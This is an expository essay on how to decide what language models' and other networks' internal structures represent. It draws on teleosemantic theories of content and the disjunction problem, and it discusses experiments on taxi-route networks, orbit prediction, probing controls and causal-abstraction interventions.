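The task a model is trained on does not settle what it represents. A model with only pre-training might work out a country's true capital in order to predict the next word. When continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might work out the right answer first and then predict a wrong one. A model that reviewers have rewarded for true answers might also produce them from patterns of wording that happen to fit the facts.

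Human ratings are also an imperfect stand-in for truth. In the weeks after the move, a reviewer who had missed the news would mark "Kraków" down. Williams could reply that reviewers favoured "Warsaw" for years because it was true and they knew it, just as frogs kept snapping at dark specks because the specks were flies. This reply is good for well-known facts, but weaker where reviewers can't easily check answers and reward those that sound confident, because their approval then explains which answers survive, whether or not those answers are true.

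### Moving the activations towards the map or the text

Williams proposes an experiment to decide which of the two structures a model represents, which requires cases where they differ. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra and the capital of Nigeria is Abuja, but in text "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos".

It also needs an internal relation that the model uses. Williams finds a candidate in work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the vector that a model added when it answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same vector during other prompts tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. If the model finds capitals this way, its answers depend on the relation between its activations for a country and for a city.

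The experimenter would make two separate, equally large changes to the activations. One would bring that relation closer to the real pairing of countries with capitals, so that "Australia" led more reliably to "Canberra". The other would bring it closer to the most common pairings in text, so that "Australia" led to "Sydney". Suppose a model with only pre-training has a loss of 2.00 on a varied set of texts, and the first change lowers it to 1.90 but the second only to 1.97. The match with the world would then contribute more to the model's success, even though success here means predicting text. For a model trained on ratings, the experimenter would count true answers instead of measuring loss.

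One difficulty is choosing the rival text structure. "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but after "the capital of Australia is" people mostly write "Canberra". A rival that ignores context is therefore too easy to rule out. If the rival includes everything about which words follow which, it matches the world wherever writers know the facts, which leaves few cases where an experiment can tell the two apart. The most useful cases would therefore be common mistakes and facts that have recently changed.

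The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses is in *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which trained probes to read coordinates from the activations for city names in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. The researchers then gave GPT-Neo prompts saying that a city "is located in the country of" and let it supply the next word. Shifting the city's activations at layer 12 in the direction that made the probe's reading more accurate raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Shifting them in the opposite direction lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

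Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best. In a related test, they changed the activations for Tokyo to fit the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier applied to GPT-Neo's last layer then gave higher scores to South American countries and lower ones to Asian countries, though not by enough to change its answer.

Williams gives two reasons why this doesn't settle the matter. First, both models had only pre-training, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers are, but Chen and colleagues measured whether the answers were true. Second, they changed only the match with the map, without changing the match with word use for comparison. The second problem seems more serious, because the true country is usually also the probable next word, so the two measures of success would usually agree. And the two structures are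 so alike that pushing Tokyo's activations away from Japan on the map probably also pushes them away from the words people use about Japan.

Two later experiments also don't compare a change towards the world with a change towards the text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found a three-dimensional region of activation space that matches the positions of objects in a scene. When the experimenters pushed the activations along its "right" direction and asked where an object was, the model's answers tended to change accordingly. But the push might act on the word "right" as easily as on the position. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed a model's answers, by swapping activations in its middle layers, and found that the spatial features were fragile and that different tasks shared few of them.

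### Training on more than prose

A model that acts in the world has success conditions that don't depend on text. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and drives its motors. If the robot hits the sofa, it has failed, however well the network has captured the statistics of its images. Giving a model images without the ability to act makes less difference. A photograph of Oslo owes its content to Oslo in a way that the word "Oslo" doesn't, but a network that only predicts images can still succeed by matching patterns among them.

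Tasks with automatic checks fall in between. If developers reward a model only when its program passes a set of tests, success depends on what the program does rather than on whether it resembles what people usually write. On Shea's account, this could give the model's states content about programs. It wouldn't give them content about the capital of Poland unless the check depended on Poland.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) looked at a simple way of adding the surroundings to the text. Its training data included transcripts of speech to children, with separate tokens for things in the environment and for spoken words. Early in training, how much an environment token helped the model predict the matching word depended on how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements followed those counts less closely, so simple co-occurrence does not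 explain everything the models learn. However, the environment still reached them as tokens that somebody had written down. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by giving a model a continuous encoding of location as an extra input, to test it on parts of Los Angeles and London that its training data didn't cover.

The most detailed evidence comes from a network trained on random walks through Manhattan, which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied in *World Modeling in Transformers*. The network receives a taxi's starting point, destination and turns so far, and predicts the next turn. For nearly all of the 4,516 intersections, they found a direction in activation space that indicates when the taxi is there. To "teleport" the taxi when it was one move from its goal, they subtracted the direction for its actual intersection and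 added the one for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the goal. In 93% of 200 trials, the network predicted the correct turn for the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8% of trials when they used random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a direction in the network's activations that controls how it uses its map. Changing the activations along this direction shifts the taxi's routes from wandering ones, like those in training, to nearly the shortest path. This closely resembles the mechanism Williams imagined for capitals, in which a model starts from the facts and adjusts its output to fit the statistics of its data.

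They conclude that the network meets two conditions for representing its world, because its structure matches that world and it exploits the match. The evidence for exploitation is far stronger than in the experiments on prose. But it doesn't help settle whether the network represents the data or the world, because every route in the data follows real streets. The rules for which turns can follow which are therefore the same as the layout of the streets, and any change that brought the activations closer to one would bring them closer to the other. The data and the streets would differ only if the city closed a street after training, as the data and the world did when Poland moved its capital.

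### The template behind the text

On Ryder's account, what a model represents depends instead on what the model-building process copied. When a modeller works from photographs of a plane, the photographs are only a stage in copying the plane. If one photograph has a crease across the wing, the model should not reproduce it, although a photocopier should.

Pre-training looks more like the photocopier. The training program receives text and rewards the network for predicting misspellings and popular myths wherever they are likely. If these are the design principles, the text is the template, and a network that has learned a widespread error about Oslo has copied the text accurately.

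But Ryder's account of the cortex supports the opposite answer, because it takes the template to be whatever explains why features such as beaks and feathers occur together. The time of year likewise explains the circle of months that remained after Karkada and colleagues' deletions. If a network is supposed to find whatever explains such patterns, the template for the circle is the time of year, and the text is only a stage in the copying, like the photographs.

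It is unclear whether anything gives a language model that design principle. The loss has no term for explanations. A network of limited size has to summarise its data, and the shortest summary often describes a hidden cause, but this could be a side effect, like the slow cooling of thick plastic. Developers also keep the architectures and training methods that produce useful models, much as natural selection kept useful brains. If they keep these methods because the resulting models get facts about the world right, then copying the world may be part of the process's function. Nobody has shown that this explains the choice of methods well enough to determine what any particular activation represents.

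If the template is whatever explains the pattern, it may differ from the property that the probe decodes. Eastern places appear more often with "learnt" because of where people write British English. The template for that part of the structure would be the history of the language, and longitude would match the structure only by accident. Distance is a better candidate where writers mention two towns together because the towns are close to each other. Karkada and colleagues derive readable coordinates from the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on distance. Patterns of this kind may explain the order of places within countries that Barenholtz found in Llama.

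Fiction makes the problem harder. Earlier research cited by Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Its place names don't refer to real places, but pre-training handles them the same way as Oslo and Rome, so its design principles can't require the network to copy a real landscape in one case and a story in the other. Training on ratings could introduce the difference, since a claim about Oslo has to fit Norway and a claim about the Shire has to fit the book, although most reviewers would check both claims against written sources.

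## How misrepresentation arises when the building process fails

In Williams's example, a language model still answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital. The model is mistaken if its states represent Poland, but not if they represent what people usually write. So a theory that assigns the wrong content to a model's states will also misclassify its errors, and some theories imply that error is impossible.

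### A state that is never wrong

Suppose a brain state represents whatever causes it. If a horse in poor light triggers the state for dogs, the state represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it isn't mistaken. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, so the state is never wrong. This is Fodor's disjunction problem. As Landau and Keren note, the causes also include the light that the dog reflects and the image on the retina, and causation alone doesn't single out the dog.

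Fodor's own answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, is that a state represents dogs when its links to other causes depend on its link to dogs. Horses trigger the state only because dogs do and some horses look like dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, horses would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if horses stopped. Ryder objects that this can't distinguish water from XYZ, the look-alike liquid on Twin Earth. Both would trigger the same state in the same way, so neither link depends on the other.

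A theory of content also has to exclude some causes of a thought from its content even when the thinker makes no mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido, and the listener thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought is about dogs, not questions, and it isn't false.

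Baker and colleagues show how a task can supply a standard for error that causation alone does not. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose that faces and sockets produce exactly the same activity in a brain area that responds to faces. If information alone determines what the activity represents, it represents "face or socket" and is always correct. But if the area's job is to help identify other people, the activity represents a face, and it is wrong whenever a socket triggers it.

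Their other example is a pair of glasses that flips the image entering the eyes. Suppose an object is on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. Without the glasses, one brain state occurs when it is on the left and another when it is on the right, so the state carries one bit of information about the object's position. The glasses swap the two states, but each still occurs with exactly one side, so the state still carries one bit. Yet the wearer, at least at first, reaches to the wrong side. No measure of information can explain this error, because the amount of information is the same with and without the glasses.

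It is natural to say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. Baker and colleagues also suggest calling this "misuse", meaning that the information is intact but the rest of the brain acts on it as if there were no glasses. The choice between the two descriptions matters if the wearer learns to reach correctly. On Shea's account, if the part of the brain that controls reaching now treats the old "left" state as a sign that something is on the right, the state now represents the right.

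### Lumps, deep holes, elms and blobs

If a model's content comes from the process that built it, only some failures of that process produce a false representation. Ryder describes two ways the automatic scale modeler can make an inaccurate model. A piece of the machine may fall off while it is running and leave a lump on the model plane. Or the machine may work exactly as built but be given an object its designer didn't foresee, with holes too deep for the modelling clay to fill.

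The deep hole raises the disjunction problem again. Suppose the clay can reach only 20 centimetres into a hole. At a scale of 1/50, a hole 20 centimetres deep becomes 4 millimetres deep in the model. Holes 30 and 60 centimetres deep also become 4 millimetres deep, when they should have become 6 and 12. A 4-millimetre hole in a model therefore correlates reliably with a hole of "20 centimetres or more" in the original, and if that is its content, it is never wrong. But on Ryder's account, the machine is supposed to shrink every distance by the same fraction, so a 4-millimetre hole stands for a 20-centimetre one and misrepresents anything deeper.

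*More about Error*, a chapter in Cummins's book, distinguishes forced errors from unforced ones. An error is forced when a system has to represent something but none of its available representations fits. Someone who has never heard of voles and takes one for a mouse may be making a forced error, while a zoologist who makes the same mistake is making an unforced one. The shallow hole is a forced error because the machine can't make a model with the right depth. The lump is unforced because the machine could have made a smooth wing and usually does.

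An accurate model can also lead to a mistake. In Ryder's example from *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Davidson applies his model of a beech tree to an elm. The model may match beeches perfectly. In Cummins's terms, its content is a beech, but its target, the thing it needs to represent on this occasion, is an elm. The error lies in the mismatch between content and target, as it did when the chess program evaluated the wrong position.

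Cummins rejects the idea that a representation's function fixes its content, but he uses function to fix the target. Ryder uses function to fix the content and identifies the target by looking at how the model is being applied. An investigator could trace which tree is affecting Davidson's brain and which tree his behaviour is directed at. If someone moved Davidson to a planet somewhat like Earth, the same method would show which of his judgements there were false, because his models would still have their templates on Earth.

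The blob that looks like Elvis Presley, by contrast, has no template, so there is no standard by which it could be an inaccurate model of anyone. Similarly, if a pattern on a piece of toast looked like the Virgin Mary except for the nose, nobody would call the difference an error.

### When is a bad copy no copy at all?

Theorists can disagree about whether a process that always fails with a certain feature misrepresents that feature or doesn't represent it at all, even though the deep hole and the blob may seem easy to tell apart because an object went into the machine in only one case.

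The builder of a machine can say that it was meant to copy holes of any depth, but natural selection has no intentions. If an animal's senses have never registered a certain feature accurately, accuracy about that feature can't explain why those senses spread, so they seem not to have the function of registering it. The animal would then have no representation of the feature, rather than a false one. Ryder can reply that selection favoured a general rule, which covers cases where it fails as well as cases where it works, just as the chameleon's mechanism covers a shade of yellow that no chameleon has encountered. The dispute then turns to how general the rule is. Two rules that agree wherever the process has succeeded would have helped the animal's ancestors equally, so past success can't show which rule selection favoured.

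A related problem affects Ryder's comparison between Swampwoman, who has no false beliefs about Millikan's cats, and a scrambled Millikan, who has many. Suppose someone scrambles Millikan's brain one connection at a time. After a few changes, she is wrong about which cat likes fish. This is plainly a false belief, because the cats still explain most of the structure she is using. After the last change, they explain none of it. Ryder himself holds that a hat melted down to make a model plane is not the template for the plane. By the same reasoning, a completely scrambled brain should have no more content about the cats than Swampwoman's does. Ryder's example is therefore persuasive only while some of the original structure survives, and there is no obvious point at which a very bad model of the cats becomes a model of nothing.

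### A taxi network with an impossible map

The network trained on random walks through Manhattan, in which Beckmann and colleagues found an internal map, first became known for seeming to lack one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained it and two others for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using routes through a street plan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and the third from 91 million random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, meaning that a street led that way.

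Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only if the chosen column is full.

They therefore used two stricter tests. In the first, the network receives two different routes that have reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and it should allow the same continuations after both. In the second, the routes end at different intersections, and the network should allow the continuations from one that are not possible from the other. A perfect score on either test is 1. The table gives the results, along with the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues later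 found they could identify from a network's activations at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Same place | Different places (recall) | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They asked the random-walk network for routes between 6,400 pairs of places, and a program added streets to a plan showing only the intersections until the plan could accommodate every route. Some of the resulting streets were labelled northwest but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above other streets. As a control, the researchers took routes from the true map and mislabelled turns at random, as often as the network made errors. These routes gave a map much closer to the real one,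 so the researchers concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in using a correct map.

Forced detours also led the networks to produce invalid routes. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with the legal turn that the network considered least likely, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes nearly every time, but its share fell to 51% when the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns.

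Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk network and traced most of its illegal turns to a different cause. The network sometimes loses track of its location. The thousands of directions that indicate intersections share a small part of activation space and are, on average, only 48 degrees from their nearest neighbours. Since the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67, a signal of strength 100 for the true intersection also activates a neighbour at that angle at 67. The neighbour becomes the stronger of the two if noise shifts the difference between them by more than 33. If the true signal drops to 50, a shift of 17 is enough.

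The signal does weaken in the conditions that Vafa and colleagues tested. Training rides start 9 moves from their destination, but half the test rides started at least 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal drops sharply, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of test rides with at least one illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and the score for recognising the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

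The impossible streets therefore come from the researchers' drawing program rather than the network's map. The program assumed that the network was tracking the taxi's location correctly, and it turned each illegal move into a street. The control doesn't rule this out, because it scattered errors at random, whereas the network's errors cluster in particular conditions. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes that ended in the same place, and in every pair they could read the correct intersection from the network's activations after both routes. This included the 94 pairs that failed the test, where the errors arose later, during the continuations.

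The random-walk network is usually best described as having an accurate map but misrepresenting the taxi's position on it, like an orrery with good gears set to the wrong date. This description fits the 25% of illegal moves in which the signal for a similar intersection was stronger than the signal for the true one. In another 24%, the true intersection's signal was still the strongest, but weaker signals for other intersections affected the choice of turn, so the network only partly misrepresented the taxi's position. In 29%, the true signal had become so weak that the strongest competing signal was for an intersection with almost nothing in common with the true one, so it is less clear that the network represented the taxi as being anywhere in particular.

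In the shortest-route network, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify few intersections reliably, and could recover the legal turns from its activations for only 18% of them. (Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the right intersection 91% of the time, but that figure is an average over positions and could be high if routes keep crossing the same busy intersections.) Changing the part of the network's activations that represents the direction of the destination does steer the taxi. The network therefore seems to represent which way to head but to lack any representation of much of the street plan. If so, its failures on detours don't come from misrepresenting the streets it leaves out.

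A change in the training method can improve the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the same random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The drawing program then produced streets visibly closer to Manhattan's. Beckmann and colleagues later compared two networks of equal size, only one of which was trained with this extra objective. A probe found the correct next intersection for 95% of legal moves in that network and 82% in the other. In Ryder's terms, the extra objective is a change in design principles. The next state depends on where a street leads, so the training directly rewards copying the connections between intersections.

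### Orbits without forces

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

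They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

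Like the impossible streets, the formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is the researchers' summary of some outputs, and it doesn't show that the original network represents gravity that way. The outputs came from a network that the researchers had retrained to give forces. Because that is now its task, its answers can be false, and many are. The original network only had to predict positions. That task doesn't require a state that matches the force, and the results give no sign of one, so for forces the original network looks more like the blob than the lumpy plane.

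The network may still have represented something else correctly. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing forces partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own vector, random at first, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the vectors with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way looked like a fuzzy cloud. However, this does not show that the network misrepresents where planets are. Its predictions are far more accurate than the probe's reconstruction, so it must keep the positions in some form that the probe misses.

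Liu and colleagues then trained smaller networks on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and gave them the coordinates as plain numbers. The result depended on how many past positions a network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method. If the planet was at p and is now at q, then after a short time t it will be at about

2q − p − t²GMq/|q|³

where GM is the strength of the sun's gravity and |q| is the distance from the sun. The first two terms repeat the planet's last step, and the third pulls it towards the sun. For example, let GM = 1 and t = 0.2, and let a planet on a circular orbit move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

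In networks given only two positions, a linear probe could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. In networks given 100 positions, the results were reversed. Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks fit an ellipse to all the earlier points and continue along it. They also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

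If this is right, the networks with the longer view accurately represent ellipses rather than misrepresenting forces. A planet's position and ellipse largely determine the force on it, so a probe would find some trace of the force even if the network never used it. A force reading of 0.9 therefore need not mean that the network has learned an approximate version of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations to check which quantities the networks use. They also found the ellipses in their own networks rather than in the original one, so we still don't know what the original represents about an orbit.

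Vafa and colleagues found another kind of near miss in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they retrained the networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. One could say that such a network misrepresents the board, or that it correctly represents a coarser fact, that the board is one of those with these legal moves. The coarser content is a disjunction, but it is more plausible here because training at any one step requires only a legal next move. However, two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later. A network that confused them would then make illegal moves and be penalised in training. So the case for saying that it misrepresents the board gets stronger the further ahead training scores its moves.

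### Nearly matching an algorithm

These verdicts compare what a network does with what it would do if it followed a certain map or law. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the same kind of comparison to explain misrepresentation. Following earlier work by Harding, they hold that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

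Their example is a task from psychology. A network receives two pairs of pictures and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, then the second, and compares the results. A network carries out this algorithm if each step corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the step. The part that corresponds to checking the second pair then represents whether those pictures match.

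Suppose a network follows this algorithm almost perfectly, but one pair of mismatched pictures puts it into the state that matching pairs normally produce, and it gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues say it is natural to conclude that the network misrepresents this pair as matching, and that this may help explain the error.

They then raise a difficulty for their own proposal. Ten pictures give 100 possible ordered pairs. Suppose the network goes wrong only when a hexagon comes before an octagon. The rule "the pictures match" describes its internal state for 99 pairs, while the rule "the pictures match, or they are a hexagon and then an octagon" describes it for all 100. Strictly speaking, the network carries out the algorithm with the second rule, and by that standard it has made no mistake. This is another case of the disjunction problem, where the exception to the rule corresponds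 to the horse in poor light.

Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the first rule partly because it is simpler, and ascribing simpler algorithms may in general lead to better predictions. But the first rule fits the network only if we add that it gets one pair wrong, which makes it as long as the second. The two rules also make the same predictions about any new picture shown to this network. The simpler rule better predicts a second network trained in the same way, which would probably make different mistakes, but that advantage comes from the training, not the first network's present structure.

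The other reason, for which they cite Buckner, is that the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. The simple algorithm is then an ideal that these corrections move the network towards. This seems the better reason, although it doesn't apply to a network that has stopped learning. For such a network, its training history can supply the standard instead. If the hexagon and octagon were labelled as different in the training examples, the network has failed to learn what it was trained to learn. If a careless labeller had marked that pair as matching, the network would have copied its examples correctly. Whether it would still be wrong depends on whether it was supposed to copy the labels or the facts behind them, as with a model plane built from a creased photograph.

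The evidence favours describing the taxi network as having an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes getting lost. Every route in its training data came from Manhattan, and strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position removes many of the illegal turns. Its behaviour alone would also fit an error-free description equally well, in which the network follows a perfect map of a strange city where some streets open only to taxis that have driven a long way and still have far to go. There is no similar evidence that the orbit network is mistaken about gravity, because nothing found inside it is close enough to Newton's law to count as a faulty version of it.

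## How to decide what an internal structure represents

Neither the taxi network's behaviour nor a probe could have shown by itself that the network had a good map and had lost its place on it. Each kind of evidence leaves several contents open, so it helps to collect it in an order where each result limits what the next one can mean:

1. Find the vehicle.
2. Rule out chance.
3. Trace the structure to the data and objective that produced it.
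4. Change the structure, including the relations within it, and watch later processing.
5. Check the effect on success at the task.
6. Compare rival contents.
7. Predict specific errors.

Baker and colleagues sort research on representation into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be usable, meaning that it bears on the system's goals, comes in a format the system could read, or both. The retina, for example, carries information about which objects are in view, but not in a readily usable format, because the brain must process it a great deal before acting on it. At the third level, the system must actually use the information. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about the direction of some of the dots, but only the neurons that affect the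 judgement count as representations at this level.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes experiments to test three criteria that Geiger and colleagues later adopted. A pattern of activations carries *information* about a property if a probe can read the property from it. The system *uses* the information if removing it makes the output worse. The pattern *misrepresents* the property in a particular case if correcting it makes the output better. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. All three experiments help test this suspicion.

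| Step | Level | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vehicle | information, or usable if a simple probe finds something relevant to the task | information |
| 2. Chance | information | information |
| 3. Data and objective | used, on some accounts | none |
| 4. Processing | used | use |
| 5. Success | used | use |
| 6. Rival contents | not settled by any level | use, in part |
| 7. Errors | usable and used | misrepresentation |

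### Find the vehicle

A signal carries information only because it could have been different. Harding therefore takes the vehicle of representation to be a layer's whole pattern of activations across many inputs, not its activation for a single input.

Researchers usually search for vehicles with probes, but a probe finds only what they thought to look for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The researchers' first probes made little progress because they targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of line width and position in the line. The researchers did better after an automatic method split the model's activations into millions of features, ten of which tracked the number of characters in the current line.

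*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, found that automatically written feature labels often miss what the features do in counting.

A successful search yields only a candidate, because the network may not use the structure found or may also hold the same information elsewhere. A failed search doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that the probe can't read.

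### Rule out chance

A probe with enough adjustable weights can learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving the same kind of probe a second task that only the probe could have learned.

In the real task, a probe predicts each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No rule of English predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe, this is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

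| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it can do nearly as well on random tags. Selectivity, the difference between accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise their tags.

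Critics have also questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike natural language because a pure memoriser solves it best. In English, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test suggested that it was the most selective. Its explanation is that the network may be able to predict the random tags, because its activations record which word is present, and this is half of what the control task needs.

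A better control tests for the particular shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by using a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they must use something besides position.

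High selectivity rules out memorisation by the probe, but it is weaker evidence that the network encodes the property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. A selective probe may still read a related property, such as a place's country when the researcher wanted its latitude. It may also read something that was present before training, so a copy of the network with random weights is a useful second baseline.

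### Trace the structure to its source

A structure that isn't due to chance may still be a by-product. If researchers know what data and objective produced it, they can change the data and predict how the structure will respond, as Karkada and colleagues did when they deleted the months' co-occurrence scores and found that the months still formed a circle. On Ryder's account, such evidence identifies the template and therefore bears directly on what the structure represents. It can't show that the network now relies on the structure.

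Later steps also depend on this one, because we can't tell whether an intervention made the system do worse until we have settled what it is supposed to achieve. Harding takes the task as given, defined by a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. But a modern language model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and Harding leaves open whether what a model picks up from examples in its prompt counts as the relevant sort of learning.

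### Swap a state between two inputs

An intervention has to replace the original state with something, and a state from another run of the same network is a convenient choice. Copying a state from one run into another is the main experiment in causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes what a network does.

Suppose the network that judges whether two pairs of pictures are alike uses the algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Given two stars followed by a circle and a square, it should answer "not alike", because only the first pair matches. The experimenter runs the network on this input and on another that ends with two triangles. The experimenter then reruns the first input, but copies in, from the second run, the part of the state that is supposed to record whether the second pair matches. The algorithm would now compare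 "match" with "match", so the network should answer "alike", even though its input still contains a circle and a square. Copying the same part from an input that ends with a moon and a heart should leave the answer unchanged, because that pair doesn't match either.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts. If 190 out of 200 do, it is 95%. The test needs both swaps that the algorithm predicts will change the output and swaps that it predicts will not. If it predicts a change in half the cases, a network whose output never changed would still score 50%.

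The relevant part of the state is rarely a set of individual units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on this task could match units to steps only after rotating the activation space. Suppose a step's result is the sum of two units' activations, which are (3, 1) for the first input and (4, 6) for the second. The sums are 4 and 10, and the differences are 2 and −2. To swap only the sum, the experimenter combines the second input's sum, 10, with the first input's difference, 2, which gives (6, 4). Later layers then run from a state that neither input produced. In general, the experimenter uses a function φ to translate the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹.

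Harding points out that swapping states assumes the second input's state is correct. If the network had misclassified the two triangles as different shapes, copying that state would install "no match", and the experiment would seem to refute an algorithm the network does follow.

### When the mapping is too free

Rotation is a mild way to redescribe a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then fits almost any network that solves the task, with a perfect score. Their theorem assumes that:

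- the possible inputs can be listed
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- some activation in every layer leads to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task.

The reason is close to Newman's. If every input produces a distinct activation, an unrestricted φ can label each activation with whatever the algorithm needs at that point. It can also map every swapped combination back to an activation that produces the required output. The fit then comes from φ acting as a lookup table.

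Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such functions can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a flexible non-linear φ, the algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, though these models can't do the task at all. With a linear φ, the fit was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

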